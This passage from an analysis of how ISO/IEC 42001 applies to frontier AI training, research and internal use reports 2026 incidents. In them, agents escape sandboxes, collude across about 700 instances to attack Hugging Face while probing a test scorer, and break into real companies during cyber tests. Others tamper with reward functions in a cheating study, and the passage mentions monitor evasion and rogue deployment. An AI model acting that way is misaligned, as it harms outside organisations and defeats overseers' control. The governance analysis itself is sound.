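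A.6.2.3 covers the design record, which would include the type of model, the learning algorithm, the training method and the hardware and software. The Annex B guidance for this control comes close to addressing the protection of model weights (the model's parameters), because it lists model stealing among the security threats to consider, along with data poisoning (tampering with the training data). It does not recommend a particular defence. If the risk assessment supported the choice, a developer could satisfy the control with anything from a sentence about theft in the design record to security measures built to resist a foreign intelligence service.

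The controls in A.7 are more concrete and suit pretraining better than most of the others. They cover data management, acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation. Larkfield has to record where its training text came from and how it selected and prepared the text. It still sets its own standards for quality, because ISO/IEC defines quality data as data meeting "the organization's data requirements for a specific context". A.7 does not require Larkfield to remove papers on dangerous pathogens from the data, but if the company removes them, it should document the criteria it used.

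Under A.4, the company documents the resources it needs at each stage, including data, tools, people, and system and computing resources (A.4.5). Annex B suggests recording where the machines are, their processing, network and storage capacity, and the environmental impact of the hardware. An auditor can use this record to find out that a large run exists. But A.4.5 applies the same way to 200 chips as to 200,000, and it requires the company to describe the computers without setting rules on who may access them.

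### A 90-day run at Larkfield

Larkfield plans to pretrain a new model on 20,000 chips for 90 days. Its system will save a checkpoint every ten days, and the ninth and last will be the finished pretrained model. The table assumes that Larkfield has not excluded any of the controls above. Few of these requirements specify a date, so the timing mostly follows from the purpose of each record. For example, a development process has to exist before anyone can follow it.

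| Time | Records the standard requires | What it leaves to Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | Risk criteria and assessment; risk treatment plan with management approval; statement of applicability; impact assessment process; development objectives and processes; requirements for the new system; data sources; computing resources | Capabilities that would count as dangerous; whether the first impact assessment comes before the run; the level of security for checkpoints |
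| Days 1 to 90 | Updates to the design and data records; a new risk assessment if one is due or a significant change occurs | Whether to test any checkpoint, for what and how thoroughly; who may copy one; what result would stop the run |
| After day 90 | A completed design and data record; an impact assessment at whichever stage the process sets | Whether the model may go on to reinforcement learning or internal use, and who decides |

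On day 40, an engineer loads the fourth checkpoint out of curiosity and finds that it can break into practice networks that Larkfield's previous model could not. If she reports this, the company should treat it as a significant change and reassess the risk. No clause requires the run to stop during the reassessment. Pausing 20,000 chips for a week is expensive, and the managers might reasonably ask whether one engineer's afternoon of testing justifies it. If they let the run continue, they might not finish the assessment until day 85, when they would have four more checkpoints to protect.

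If the engineer never loaded the checkpoint, Larkfield would finish its run on schedule with complete records and learn about the ability some weeks later. It would still have conformed to every requirement in the table.

### Adding controls of the company's own

A defender of the standard can reply that Larkfield is free to fill every one of these gaps. That is true, and clause 6.1.3 even requires additional controls where the ones in Annex A are not enough to treat a risk. Larkfield could add these four:

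- Staff test every checkpoint for its ability to break into computers, within three days of saving it.
- If a checkpoint succeeds on more than half of a fixed set of tasks, the system suspends the run until the head of security approves its continuation.
- Checkpoints stay encrypted on a separate network, and two people must approve any copy.
- The risk assessment starts again whenever a run uses more than three times the computing power of the previous one.

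An outside auditor can now ask for the test results from day 40, when previously nobody outside Larkfield could check whether it had kept its promise to test. If Larkfield skipped the test to save time, it has broken a requirement of its own management system. That is a nonconformity, which the company has to correct to keep its certificate.

Several developers have written comparable rules outside ISO/IEC 42001. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that the policies it covered set conditions for halting development as well as deployment, and typically provided for evaluations during training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" capability threshold, "irrespective of deployment plans". A company could copy a rule like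 that into its statement of applicability almost word for word.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach to reducing risk as informed by several standards, including ISO/IEC 42001. The framework's risk processes apply to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. A developer can thus draw on the standard for its general approach while keeping its strictest training rules in a separate policy. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has little basis for enforcing that policy unless the management system incorporates it.

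Controls that a company sets for itself have other limits. Larkfield chooses the threshold, and its designated managers can approve a higher one next year as long as they document the change and the risk assessment supports it. Audits are also annual, so a 90-day run can begin and end between two visits, and the auditor may discover in March that nobody tested the checkpoints in October. That finding would improve the next run but would not change the model already trained.

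### OpenAI's training pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, interrupted its training twice in late summer 2026. These interruptions show the kind of decision a developer may have to make during a run. This test assumes that all of OpenAI's training teams were within the scope of an ISO/IEC 42001 management system.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and to early evidence that a new model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it ran smaller ones to test its safeguards and see how the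 models behaved.

Alongside the pause, OpenAI tightened the isolation of untrusted code, restricted network access and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It also expanded its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute used by the monitored activity. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Help Net Security reports that the higher standards caused significant costs and delays to research.

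On 20 September, a model in a training run got past OpenAI's restrictions and reached the internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused work on its most capable models. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes this as a pause in training and testing to allow for safety and security work.

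Accounts of the reason for the September pause differ somewhat. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, linked it to an agent that had got around the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, links it to a growing number of reports of agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. OpenAI may well have had both in mind.

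ISO/IEC 42001 would have required some of the work around these pauses. After the July incident, clause 8.2 would have called for a new risk assessment, because a break-in by a company's own agents would almost certainly count as a significant change. If the assessment found the risk unacceptable, clause 6.1.3 would have required treatment. Obvious options include better isolation, a smaller run, or a decision by designated managers to accept the remaining risk.

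Whether the breach on 20 September counted as a nonconformity would depend on what OpenAI had written down beforehand. If its management system included a rule that models in training must not reach the internet, the company had failed to meet its own requirement. Clause 10.2 would then require it to control and correct the problem and to consider how to remove the cause. Without such a rule, an auditor might find only a gap in the risk assessment. The clause does not specify a pause in either case, for that model or for others.

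### The paper on safety cases

On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines for the documentation it thinks developers should have before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as a goal the company is still working towards, and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

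*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI has applied the idea earlier, to the question of whether it is safe to continue training. A statement of applicability lists controls and the reasons for including them, whereas a safety case has to argue that the controls are good enough. Larkfield could list "encrypted checkpoints" in its statement and give a sound reason for including them. A safety case would also have to explain why encryption would stop the thieves Larkfield is worried about, and what would happen if it didn't.

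*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the review procedure. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within the time limit, the run pauses automatically. A new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan for pausing every affected run.

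Other parts of the guidelines concern evidence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes keeping tamper-proof records of what agents did and, subject to a safety analysis, having checkpoints from frontier runs attack the test environments to find gaps. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide things from monitors that read that reasoning. IT之家 adds that a developer should be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model's outputs, for instance to generate data or grade other models, and undo the effects if necessary.

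The table compares OpenAI's steps with the nearest provisions of ISO/IEC 42001, on the same assumption that the training teams were in scope.

| OpenAI's step | Nearest provision | Would it have required the step? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in August | Clause 8.2, new risk assessment | The assessment, yes; the pause, no |
| Largest run on hold until smaller runs provide evidence | A.6.1.3, development processes | Only if OpenAI's own process made this a condition |
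| Tighter isolation and network limits | Clause 6.1.3, risk treatment | Some treatment if the risk was unacceptable, but not this one in particular |
| September pause in training and testing | Clause 10.2, nonconformity | A response if the breach broke a written rule; not a pause |
| Safety documentation before a run continues | Clauses 6.1.2 and 6.1.3; A.6.2.3, design record | Several of the records, but no argument that the run is safe |
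| Dissent report and individual vetoes | Clause 6.1.3, management approval | Approval of the treatment plan only |
| Automatic pause after an unanswered alert | None specific | Only as a control OpenAI added itself |
| Tracing the outputs of a misaligned model | A.7, data provenance | Mostly, where the outputs became training data; not where the model graded others |

Data provenance is the closest match, and it comes from a control that most readers would associate with copyright and privacy. For nearly everything else, ISO/IEC 42001 would have required OpenAI to assess a risk and act on it, but would have let the company choose the action. If OpenAI had already adopted the September guidelines as its own controls, the answers in the last column would mostly be "yes". An auditor would also have an easier job than usual, since 卜 reports that the guidelines call for giving auditors enough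 access to check the content of a safety case.

The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and not internal or external deployment. This gap matters for Larkfield because it leaves out a 90-day pretraining run, though not the reinforcement learning that follows it. Excluding pretraining makes some sense, because a model at that stage only predicts text and does not use tools. But a thief can still copy its weights, and staff can load a checkpoint into software that has tools.

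By November, OpenAI had turned some of this into a more general procedure. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. The company also concluded that developers should, for now, train frontier models without live internet access. This rule would make a good additional control under clause 6.1.3 because an auditor can check whether a training cluster has an internet connection.

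Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took a similar approach when it moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January after raising the security and safety standards that it must meet first. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve the alignment of its models, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay could last longer if the safeguards are not ready, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026). ISO/IEC 42001 would have allowed Anthropic to start in November if its designated managers had accepted the remaining risk after a risk assessment.

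Such delays set a company back against its rivals, so developers are less likely to write strict controls for themselves. At the end of November, OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for industry-wide standards. Anews reports that OpenAI proposed capability thresholds that developers could cross only after showing sufficient safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor a model reliably. One proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Larkfield could easily calculate it for all nine of its checkpoints. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no such threshold, so if Larkfield adopts one and its competitors do not, they can train models beyond it and keep their certificates.

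## Capability research and testing before release

Larkfield's research team would have more trouble with the standard than its pretraining team. A pretraining run usually leads to a product, so managers can describe an intended use even if they have to guess at the details. A week-long experiment on a modified model has no product, outside user or deployment plan. The standard requires an impact assessment to consider the technical and social setting in which a system is deployed, but this model will never be deployed.

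Such work can still harm people who don't know about it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had broken into other companies' computers during testing. In both cases, the models included one that the company had built for internal research.

### Three kinds of research

*Method research* compares ways of training, usually on small models. For example, Larkfield might train forty small models over a weekend to compare two ways of ordering the training data. The researcher doesn't care what any of the models can do, so they have no requirements to meet and no task to perform. This work is hard to describe as developing an AI system. It becomes part of development when the pretraining team adopts the better method, and the team could then record the source of that choice in the design record for the next large model.

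*Capability experiments* change a large model to make it better at something. The main model in the OpenAI incident came from such work. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model, and was trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other abilities. Only a small number of staff used it, and OpenAI never intended to release it. Even without a customer, building such a model is developing an AI system on any ordinary reading, because people made it for a purpose and gave it tools and tasks.

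Some experiments on large models deliberately produce misbehaviour in order to study it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model the company deliberately trained in 80 environments where it could cheat, to find out what would happen without the usual protections. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems, tampered with its own reward function and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. A second model simulated the result of every action, so none of them had real effects. The experiment produced useful evidence about how misbehaviour arises, but a risk assessment based on the model's intended use would have had little information to draw on, because the model existed only to be studied.

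*Dangerous capability tests* measure harmful abilities. OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation, for instance, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that block dangerous activity in its products, because they would have hidden how much the model could do. Testing is better classified as part of making a system than as use, even though the tester runs the model and gives it tasks. This is because ISO/IEC's list of roles puts "AI testers and evaluators" among the producers of AI rather than its customers and users.

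| Work | Developing an AI system? | Verification and validation? | Use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method research on small models | Doubtful until the results go into a larger model | No | No |
| Experiments on a large model's capabilities | Yes | Only if staff test the result against set requirements | Only if staff also give the model other work |
| Dangerous capability tests | Yes, as testing | Usually, for a model meant for release; doubtful for a research model | Arguably, but the list of roles treats it as production |

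Most method research is therefore none of the three. A company whose scope statement says "development" could plausibly interpret that word to exclude such research, but could much less easily exclude the other two kinds.

### Verification and validation under A.6.2.4

In ISO's vocabulary, verification means confirming with objective evidence that something meets its specified requirements, and validation means confirming that it meets the requirements for a particular intended use. Control A.6.2.4 requires an organization to document how it will verify and validate its AI systems and to set criteria for using those measures. *AI system verification and validation*, a guide from the compliance vendor Cyberday, explains that setting criteria means specifying how and when to carry out the measures. Larkfield might verify its assistant by checking that it meets a requirement to answer 95% of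 a set of billing questions correctly, then validate it by watching whether a customer's staff can do their work with it.

As with the other controls, the guidance leaves most of the content to the company. According to the University of Edinburgh's slides, organizations should follow Annex B where possible, and the standard refers to other standards for detail on subjects such as safety and security. Thamer James, paraphrasing the guidance on deployment, suggests that release criteria should include the verification and validation stages, with recorded results from both. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2025) gives more detailed guidance on techniques including simulation and formal methods, which use mathematical proof.

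A dangerous capability test is meant to measure how much harm a model could do. A model can pass or fail only if the company sets a limit, such as "no more than five of fifty intrusion tasks without extra safeguards". Larkfield could then use the test as verification. Even so, a model with its safeguards off differs from the product customers will receive, so the result provides little evidence of whether the safeguards work. Validation hardly makes sense for a research model without an intended use.

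A.6.2.4 is also about checking the model, and doesn't require the test itself to be safe for people outside the organization. NIST's comparison of the standard with its own framework matches the control's guidance to practices for testing, identifying incidents and sharing information, but the comparison doesn't oblige anyone to follow those practices.

The general clauses are more help, because clause 6.1.2 requires the company to assess the risks of any test within the scope. The assessment must consider consequences for "the organization, individuals and societies". "The organization" is the company running the test, so another company whose servers the model attacks isn't clearly on the list. It would have to count as part of society, or be covered through its staff and users. An auditor would probably accept that, since ISO/IEC's definition of an interested party includes any organization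 that an activity can affect. But a company whose risk form lists only the clause's three categories could easily overlook other companies' servers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test its internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on these models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's production systems, gained full control of at least one production machine, and took credentials and some internal data. They also downloaded four private code repositories. During the attack, they used a customer's account at another, unnamed company and broke into an application a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal.

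Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, informed Hugging Face, and disclosed the link publicly the next day.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' activity seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's automated scorer worked. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or remedies.

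If ExploitGym had been within the scope of an ISO/IEC 42001 management system, OpenAI would have had to assess the test's risks beforehand, choose controls and have designated managers accept the remaining risk. It would have been hard to write that assessment without considering that agents trying to break into a practice target might break into something else. But OpenAI had already considered uncontrolled network activity and put controls in place against it, so a formal assessment might well have listed the same controls, with the same result. ISO/IEC notes that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

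The standard might have had more effect on where OpenAI applied its monitoring. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already monitored models' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. An auditor whose scope covered all three activities could have asked why the tests of hacking ability had less monitoring than the coding work. OpenAI might have replied that the tests ran in an isolated environment, and many auditors would have accepted that answer in June.

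### Warnings and clause 10.2

Under Clause 10.2, an organization must respond to a nonconformity, such as a breach of one of its own rules, by controlling and correcting the problem and dealing with the consequences. It must then determine the cause, look for similar cases, take any action needed to remove the cause, and check that the action worked. It must also keep records of the nonconformity and its response. ISO's management system standards share the wording of these requirements.

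OpenAI had several opportunities to start such a process before the attack:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired it, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

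The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the messages between agents were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals should have led it to respond sooner.

If OpenAI's management system had included a rule against unauthorized internet access, the observation in May would have been a nonconformity. OpenAI would have had to find out why it happened, check whether it was happening elsewhere, and record the findings. In July, the people repairing the service could have read that record and seen that the problem was more than an outage. This is probably the best argument for including capability research in the scope.

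This is still only a possibility, because clause 10.2 sets no deadline for finding a cause, doesn't require tests to stop in the meantime, and allows a response in proportion to the effects. In May, a few agents reaching the internet may have looked minor. The team could have opened a record, given it a low priority and still been working on it when the agents reached Hugging Face.

Clause 10.2 would have required much of what OpenAI did after the attack, though not in the same form. The company removed ExploitGym from use and, on 25 July, stopped all training and inference on the research model and its derivatives. It also began to define more clearly who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The clause's requirement of "dealing with the consequences" should include telling Hugging Face, although this isn't explicit. The clause would not have required OpenAI to publish a report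 or let in outside investigators.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and training data. Under ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, a company can investigate its own nonconformities and determine what caused them.

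### Anthropic's evaluations and its supplier

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in response to OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations, and that the earliest incidents dated from April. All three happened during exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve secret information.

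Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was online, and it used credentials stolen from a security firm to get further into that firm's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the target was real and stopped. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

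An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew this until Anthropic's review.

The controls in A.10 should help with this kind of problem. They require an organization to allocate responsibilities between itself and its partners and suppliers, and to have a process for ensuring that what suppliers provide fits its own approach to responsible AI. Clause 8.1 also requires the organization to control outside services relevant to its management system, and its statement of applicability can exclude controls but not clauses.

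Where testing is in scope, these duties probably apply to a supplier that provides a test environment, because the supplier runs part of an activity that the management system covers. A company could argue that they don't, since ISO/IEC's introduction mentions suppliers that provide or develop AI systems, whereas Irregular provided a place to test one. If the duties applied, Anthropic would have had to decide which company was responsible for checking that the test environment was isolated.

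However, a written responsibility doesn't ensure that anyone does the check properly. Larkfield could satisfy A.10 with a contract clause such as "the supplier confirms isolation before delivery". A supplier that shared its client's mistake would sign that in good faith. The standard doesn't require a technical test of the connection before each run. Anthropic's certificate also wouldn't bind Irregular, which would need its own management system or a contract with specific terms.

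Anthropic introduced such terms in August. It paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its internal ones. It then asked every organization that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, the test environment should have no internet access, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should first have the model probe the environment for weaknesses, under close supervision. Each prompt should state what the model may and may not attack, and a monitor should end any run that goes outside those limits.

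Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable. OpenAI's experience supports this. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack were from that group. Larkfield could make solvability one of its criteria under A.6.2.4, which would improve the measurement as well as reduce the risk.

The conditions also apply to testers that aren't suppliers in the usual sense. On 4 August, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. The institute had deliberately given the model access. A developer's management system has no authority inside a government institute, but the developer can attach conditions to its models.

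### Finding the right cause

On 30 July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning that the main fault lay in how people had set up the tests. In a later assessment, it withdrew much of this explanation and found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. When the researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in its record with clearer signs that the internet was real, it generally kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

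Under clause 10.2, the first explanation would have pointed to better checks on the connection, which might have prevented a repeat in the same test environment. But ISO/IEC defines corrective action as eliminating the cause of a nonconformity and preventing recurrence, and part of the cause was in the models. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how well these results predict behaviour outside a simulation, but a rate of 30% is not evidence that the cause is gone.

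A company in this position would have to decide whether to keep the nonconformity open, perhaps for years, or close it because network controls now contain the problem. Under the standard, the company makes that judgement, and the auditor can challenge it.

Anthropic's first search also missed an incident from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company found this fourth incident in August, while collecting records for an independent review by METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. An auditor who samples a few dozen test records a year would have had almost no chance of finding the January incident, but could have asked whether Anthropic was checking its evaluations for such incidents. The company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.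 Anthropic wrote in August that its security work in the spring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

### Whether early research belongs in the scope

There is a reasonable case for leaving early research out. A large developer may train thousands of small models a year, most of them too weak to be worth stealing. If a researcher had to write a risk assessment and wait for approval before a two-hour experiment, she would run fewer experiments or describe them too vaguely for the records to be useful. She may also not know in advance what she is looking for. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 refers to the need for a balance between "governance mechanisms and innovation", and some laws exempt research.

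Safety research could also suffer. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to cheat as part of such research. That plan would look alarming on a risk form, and a cautious manager might have refused to approve it.

These arguments are convincing for forty small models trained over a weekend but much weaker for a frontier model with tools and reduced safeguards, which is what both companies were testing when the incidents happened. The standard's introduction also allows organizations to apply the requirements according to risk, so a company can treat the two cases differently.

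OpenAI now does something similar in its own rules. It requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether the model will become a product makes no difference. Larkfield could define the scope of its management system the same way, but it would have to choose the threshold carefully:

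- *Internet access* would be a poor choice. OpenAI and Anthropic both believed that the agents in these tests couldn't reach the open internet, so a rule that covered only connected experiments would have excluded both cases.
- *Model size* is easy to check before an experiment starts, but it would miss a small model that had become unusually good at one dangerous task.
- *Capability* is closer to the actual risk. The difficulty is that someone has to test the model to find out whether it is above the threshold, and that test needs to be in scope already.
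- *Access to tools* is also easy to check, and it would have included every agent in these incidents. It would not cover the theft of a model that has no tools.

Larkfield would do best to combine the last three, so that an experiment needs full treatment if it meets any of them. It should also put the threshold in its risk assessment and statement of applicability rather than in its scope, so that all research is in scope. ISO/IEC allows a company to assess AI systems in groups, so one short assessment could cover every small-model experiment and explain why most controls don't apply. This might take the research team an afternoon a year. If a small model later turned out to be dangerous, the assessment would at least contain a written assumption that someone could correct.

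## Internal use of unreleased models

Larkfield's internal-agent team fits ISO/IEC 42001 more easily than its research team does, because running an unreleased model to write the company's code is use of an AI system on any reading. ISO/IEC 42001 refers in its introduction to managing the issues and risks "arising from using AI in an organization". Under clause 4.1, Larkfield can be the agent's developer, deployer and user at once.

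The controls on use in Annex A (A.9) apply whether or not anyone outside the company can buy the system. They place the same duties on a hospital using a purchased scheduling tool and a frontier developer using an unreleased coding agent. Larkfield could still leave its agents out of the certification's scope, as it could its other teams.

### How much work internal models do

Most of the public figures on internal use are Anthropic's own data about itself. Its June 2026 paper *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Engineers also merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

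In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, this means the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

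A monitor screens every action on that platform before it goes ahead. In August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. According to Raj, the system also flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passes about 50 of them to people. These figures cover one platform. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* covers topics from the company's August report, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

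Outsiders can check little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as depending almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

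METR has also studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people knowing.

Internal use can begin well before release. A chart in Anthropic's June essay marks internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's release, and research staff were already estimating in March how much more they produced with it. OpenAI's dates are somewhat firmer. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 20 July, concerns an internal model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had announced that result about two months earlier and in July still allowed only limited internal access. Any release would therefore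 come at least two months after the model's first internal use.

### Controls on use, deployment and monitoring

Control A.9.2 requires documented processes for responsible use, and A.9.3 requires documented objectives to guide that use. Larkfield writes both. A good objective, such as "an engineer reviews every change that an agent makes to training code", can be checked against records.

A.9.4 requires the organization to ensure that people use an AI system according to its intended uses and documentation. The guidance, as reproduced by the British consultancy AvISO, recommends monitoring the system, applying human oversight where required and keeping event logs that can show whether people use it as intended. It also says that if a system causes concern even when staff follow the instructions, the organization should tell the relevant people internally and any outside supplier.

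A.6.2.5 requires Larkfield to document a deployment plan and make sure a system meets appropriate requirements before deployment. The requirements can include tests, performance targets, user trials and management sign-off, according to AvISO. The guidance also recommends considering whether the organization deploys components separately. This matters for an internal agent because Larkfield might keep the same agent software for a year and put a newer model into it every few weeks.

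A.6.2.6 covers the system's operation and monitoring, which ISMS.online summarizes as support and continuous evaluation against set criteria. A.6.2.8 requires event logs at least while the system is in use. A.3.3 requires a process for reporting concerns about the organization's role with AI systems, and A.8.4 requires a plan for telling users about incidents.

| Control | Evidence Larkfield could show for its coding agent |
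|---|---|
| A.9.2, processes for responsible use | A procedure for who may start an agent and who approves new kinds of work; recent approvals |
| A.9.3, objectives for responsible use | The objective on reviewing training code; the monthly share of changes that engineers reviewed |
| A.9.4, intended use | A list of permitted tasks, tools and accounts; a comparison of that list with the logs |
| A.6.2.5, deployment | A plan dated before staff got access; test results; the name of the manager who signed |
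| A.6.2.6, operation and monitoring | A description of the monitor; past alerts and what staff did about them; a history of model updates |
| A.6.2.8, event logs | Commands, file changes and network connections for a session the auditor picks; the retention period |
| A.3.3, reporting of concerns | The reporting channel; an anonymized report and the response to it |
| A.8.4, communication of incidents | The incident plan; a notice sent to staff after a past incident |

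Larkfield would already have most of this, since software teams routinely record who changed what and who approved it. But if Larkfield's agents made a billion decisions a month, an auditor could read only a tiny fraction of the logs and would have to examine how the company searches them.

### When internal access becomes deployment

The requirements in A.6.2.5 apply before deployment, so Larkfield has to know when deployment happens. ISMS.online describes deployment as introducing a system into a live environment. An agent that edits Larkfield's real code is in a live environment, even if all its users work for Larkfield. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most cases "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. Their finding concerns laws rather than ISO standards, but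 it suggests that the broad reading is normal.

The date of deployment is harder to identify. Suppose a researcher at Larkfield loads a checkpoint on Monday to see whether it can fix a bug. It can, so she uses it for the rest of the week, and by the following Friday thirty colleagues are using it too. Nobody has decided to deploy it. The guidance on A.6.2.5 refers to criteria that a system meets before release, but this model has gone from experiment to everyday tool without a release.

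*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, discusses a similar problem with reporting. Internal systems can change continuously through further training and redeployment, so there may be no natural moment to report on them. For the same reason, there may be no natural moment to write a deployment plan.

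A company can create a checkpoint before internal use. Before wide internal deployment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment. Larkfield could require a similar test before anyone outside the training team uses a model for work that the company will keep. A day is short for testing a model that can work on one task for several days, but an auditor could ask for the test's date and result. The training team could still use the model before the test, when the company may know least about it.

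### What "intended use" leaves open

Larkfield might document the intended use of its agent as "writing, testing and maintaining Larkfield's software". That would probably satisfy A.9.4, but it would rule out very little. To do this work, the agent may need to read every code repository, start jobs on the training cluster and hold passwords for other services. Most of the risk comes from these permissions, which the description of intended use does not limit.

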